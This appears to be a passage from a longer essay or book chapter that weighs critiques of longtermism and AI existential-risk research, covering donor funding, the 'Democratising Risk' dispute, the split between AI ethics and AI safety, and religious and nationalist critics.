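In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach object to how the debate handles power. They ask how much people today should give up to protect future generations, who should give it up, and who gets to decide. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to protection from asteroids, with universities ordered to track them and factories making missiles to deflect them. Almost everyone would call that too much, but it is hard to say what the right amount would be.

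Kaspersen and Wallach ask readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology might harm people soon and wipe out humanity later. He could reduce the pressure for regulation by promoting philosophers who worry about the distant danger. They do not doubt the philosophers' good intentions, but they think such a billionaire can use them as a Trojan horse. Kaspersen and Wallach write that institutes studying existential risk get much of their funding from the same billionaires who are developing AI, and that money for research on present harms is much harder, "if not impossible", to get.

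They give no figures, but the first statement is true of some donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and led an early investment round in Anthropic. The suggestion that talk of extinction protects AI companies fits badly with the case of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

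Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In their experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but it doesn't show how foundations or ministries divide their funding, where a grant for one project leaves less money for another.

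Kaspersen and Wallach also find longtermism throughout *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General that uses the word "long-termism". However, planning for future generations is much older and broader than longtermist philosophy, and the declaration that governments adopted in 2024 stopped well short of strong longtermism.

One longtermist, replying to critics of this kind, conceded that efforts to avoid extinction have racist and eugenic precedents, and that people should be wary when a largely white, Western and male group talks about how to fix everything. But he thought the critics were studying the movement's predecessors and ignoring what its members do, how often they admit uncertainty, and how many of them also give to the global poor.

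Another defender of longtermism added that human extinction would kill people everywhere, most of whom are not white. This is a strong answer to the charge that preventing extinction helps only the privileged, but it applies only to measures that save people now alive. As in the earlier example, removing a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone would save 82 million living people in expectation. A sealed shelter that kept 10,000 rich people alive through the disaster would reduce the risk of extinction by the same percentage point but save only 100 living people in expectation. Someone who counts all possible future people may find the shelter almost as valuable as preventing the disaster, even though it would not save a family in Lagos with no place in it.

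Critics in the same discussion said that some donors who used to give to global health now give to longtermist causes, and that children who would have had mosquito nets may have died as a result. The defender replied that this is a net harm to the poor only if one leaves out future people, including future poor people. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade people who hold a person-affecting view or who think donors have no authority to make this trade for others. One participant asked what qualifies effective altruists to decide on other people's behalf, and noted that many charities now involve the people they serve in decisions about grants. Donors could similarly ask people alive now what they would give up for future people, who cannot be consulted.

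### A draft that colleagues wanted to stop

Most evidence about pressure on critics comes from the critics themselves. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, published "Democratising Risk". They argued that the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and the view that more total welfare is always better. They said scholars had built these values into the definition of existential risk, so people with other values could not easily use the field's central concept. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might end separately from how bad that would be, and to give the public more say in which risks to take.

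In a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer and Kemp described losing sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They said some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear it would offend funders. They did not know whether the fear was justified, but they thought it unhealthy for a field to depend on a few wealthy donors whom scholars are afraid to upset.

Two people with influence over that money replied in public. Beckstead wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, said he was glad they had published the paper and that whoever had warned them about funders did not speak for his organisation.

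All of these statements could be true. A junior researcher may keep quiet because she fears punishment from a funder who would never punish her. The debate would then lose her criticism even though the funder had excluded nobody. A colleague may also advise against publication because he thinks the argument is weak, but mention the funders because that is easier to say.

The account is good evidence that two critics met resistance and that some of their colleagues feared for their funding. It can't show that critics in general do worse than other people. If nine out of ten critics who apply for grants are rejected, they have done no worse than anyone else if the funder rejects nine in ten of all applicants. If it rejects only half, the critics' results need an explanation, though their proposals might still have been weaker. Nobody can tell which case applies without the other applicants'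 results.

Public accounts are also an unreliable guide to how common exclusion is. They can overstate it because people who criticised longtermism and suffered nothing have little reason to write about it, and understate it because people who gave up and left may not write either. Another critic of longtermism says he lost three collaborators because they feared for their careers, but only the collaborators could confirm their reasons.

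In 2022, effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. This shows that they welcomed some criticism, but a contest they ran themselves was unlikely to attract people who had already given up on the movement.

### Money, jobs and papers

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* as a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They argue that calculations about extinction create an "illusion of neutrality", because moral views that are easy to put into numbers automatically outweigh those that are not. An analyst can record extinction as the loss of eight billion lives, but has no obvious number for a woman's right not to have police software single her out.

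A longtermist could accept rights as limits on what anyone may do and look for the best outcome within those limits. Loi and colleagues reply that existing attempts to make longtermism compatible with duties still treat people as containers of value. They also say longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a common danger. But they mention in a note that MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracy among the major challenges ahead. The same list leaves out the environmental damage from AI's energy use, which is a better example of neglect.

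Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, as evidence of who gets resources. They took the figure from a 2023 forum post rather than the funder's own list of grants, so it was already two years out of date when they used it. They give no figure for research on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, so the sum alone cannot show an imbalance. Other foundations have committed large amounts to such work. In 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 a coalition led by MacArthur and Omidyar promised $500 million over five years. Some of the promised money may never be granted, and some might have gone to similar work anyway, but the promises do show that Kaspersen and Wallach's "impossible" is wrong today, whether or not it was right in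 2022.

Crary argues more broadly that tax exemptions let wealthy donors decide how to spend money that voters might otherwise have controlled. That applies to the Ford and MacArthur foundations as much as to Open Philanthropy. If the participation claim is about the power of unelected donors, funding the other side equally would not solve the problem.

Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. The placement establishes access, but it doesn't show what advice the fellow gave, whether Heinrich followed it, or whether anyone with different values had wanted the place. Loi and colleagues also looked at Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on social impacts than on speculative dangers.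 Adverts from a single month are weak evidence, and they show which subjects the companies wanted to study, not which people they turned away.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly literature in September 2024 and found 233 records on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, they had 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They report that almost none of the papers discusses the conditions on which AI development depends, such as investment, access to chips, data centres and the political climate. The papers usually present AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing.

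The study by Bareis and colleagues is more systematic than a reading of a few famous texts, and it supports the framing claim about social and political conditions. It is weaker evidence about values, because a paper might discuss the supply of chips at length and still ignore religion, or ignore chips and give great weight to each nation's interests. Bareis and colleagues also did not read a comparable set of papers on other AI risks. If papers on biased hiring software rarely mention chips either, the omission is a habit of academic writing in general and is not specific to people who worry about extinction.

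They describe longtermism as the view that future lives are more valuable than present ones, although longtermists usually value each life equally and base their case on the enormous number of future lives. They also credit Andreessen, along with the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance, with helping to make existential risk central to American policymaking. This claim is hard to believe given Andreessen's hostility to people who want to slow AI, and it is the kind of mistake that Brennan warns about.

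Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations took place within either the safety community or the ethics community. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two. The 80 per cent figure needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If researchers chose partners at random, half of all pairs would come from the same community when the two were equal in size, and 82 per cent would when one had nine times as many members as the other. Even more separation than chance would produce would not show who had caused it, since both groups may prefer people who share their methods.

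### Are there only two sides?

AI researchers often describe this separation as a conflict between "AI ethics", which covers harms such as discrimination and exploitation, and "AI safety", which covers the loss of control over powerful systems. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Other researchers worried about AI's effects on society objected that the letter concentrated on speculative dangers and ignored harms already happening.

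Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the two camps are partly a stereotype. They also object to the labels, because calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon go away, and using "safety" only for extinction suggests that a man the police arrested because of faulty software was safe.

Critical studies and testimony record complaints about exclusion from both sides. People in AI ethics say that the safety camp is too uniform to speak for humanity, attracts most of the money, and dismisses their expertise. Some add that extinction is the main AI risk that a comfortable elite has any reason to fear. Some have suffered professionally for raising concerns about present harms, often at companies that now claim to care about AI risk. Gebru says that Google dismissed her in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers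 of large language models, while Google said that she had resigned. Her complaint is about a technology company, not longtermists. People in AI safety complain that the other side insults them and punishes them socially for raising serious concerns in good faith. Since both sides make such complaints, the complaints alone do not establish which side is excluded.

According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the main disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics is factual. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. The two camps also have different values. Safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who are already worst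 off. But both can accept that each person counts equally, just as doctors can agree that every patient matters while disagreeing about whether to treat the sickest first or to treat as many as possible.

Both camps want stronger regulation, think companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, and worry that bad design choices made now will be difficult to undo. Bristow and colleagues fear that sorting people into two sides will make these shared aims harder to pursue and will hide anyone who fits neither description.

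### Believers, conservatives and nationalists

Ruth, the devout mother from earlier sections, fits into neither AI ethics nor AI safety. Even if both groups had equal funding and equal numbers of seats on every panel, there could still be nobody present who thinks as she does.

The best evidence that religious people are missing from the debate comes from one of its participants, the Future of Life Institute. The institute has written that most of the world's people take part in a traditional religion but that strategic discussions of AI largely lack their perspectives, and it has started a programme to help religious groups contribute. Its statement carries more weight than an outsider's complaint because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own field's narrowness, though it may have wanted to show that its programme was needed. Surveys of effective altruists, which find few religious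 believers or conservatives, support this.

These counts don't show why people are missing. A discussion group that always meets on Friday evenings will lose observant Jews even if its organiser wants them there, and their absence supports the participation claim. If a conservative student leaves because she finds a meeting about the moral status of software silly, her absence mostly doesn't support the claim, because nobody kept her out.

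Some religious critics worry more about the plans than about the meetings. An article from the University of Fribourg, in a series on the TESCREAL movements, raises the questions of who decides which changes to human beings are favourable and who will enjoy them. Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who joined the Orthodox Church, argues in *Against the Machine* (2025) that modern technology cuts people off from their past, people, places and prayers. His claim is about outcomes, and his evidence is mostly historical and personal. It can show that machines and markets have already broken up ways of life that people valued. Whether a particular plan for AI would do the same depends on its rules, such as whether a village may refuse the technology and still trade with its neighbours.

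Kingsnorth and Crary both think that wealthy technologists present their own values as humanity's, and both distrust the economic system that made those technologists rich. In its place, Crary hopes for new values and liberating social change, while Kingsnorth wants to recover attachments that many progressives regard as confining.

Nationalist critics are harder to describe as marginalised. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals. Few people at his conference would feel at home in a seminar on digital minds, where definitions of a good future may leave out their country altogether. But while his side may have little influence on the literature about the far future, it has much more on near-term American policy, since Hawley can propose laws and summon company executives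 to hearings.
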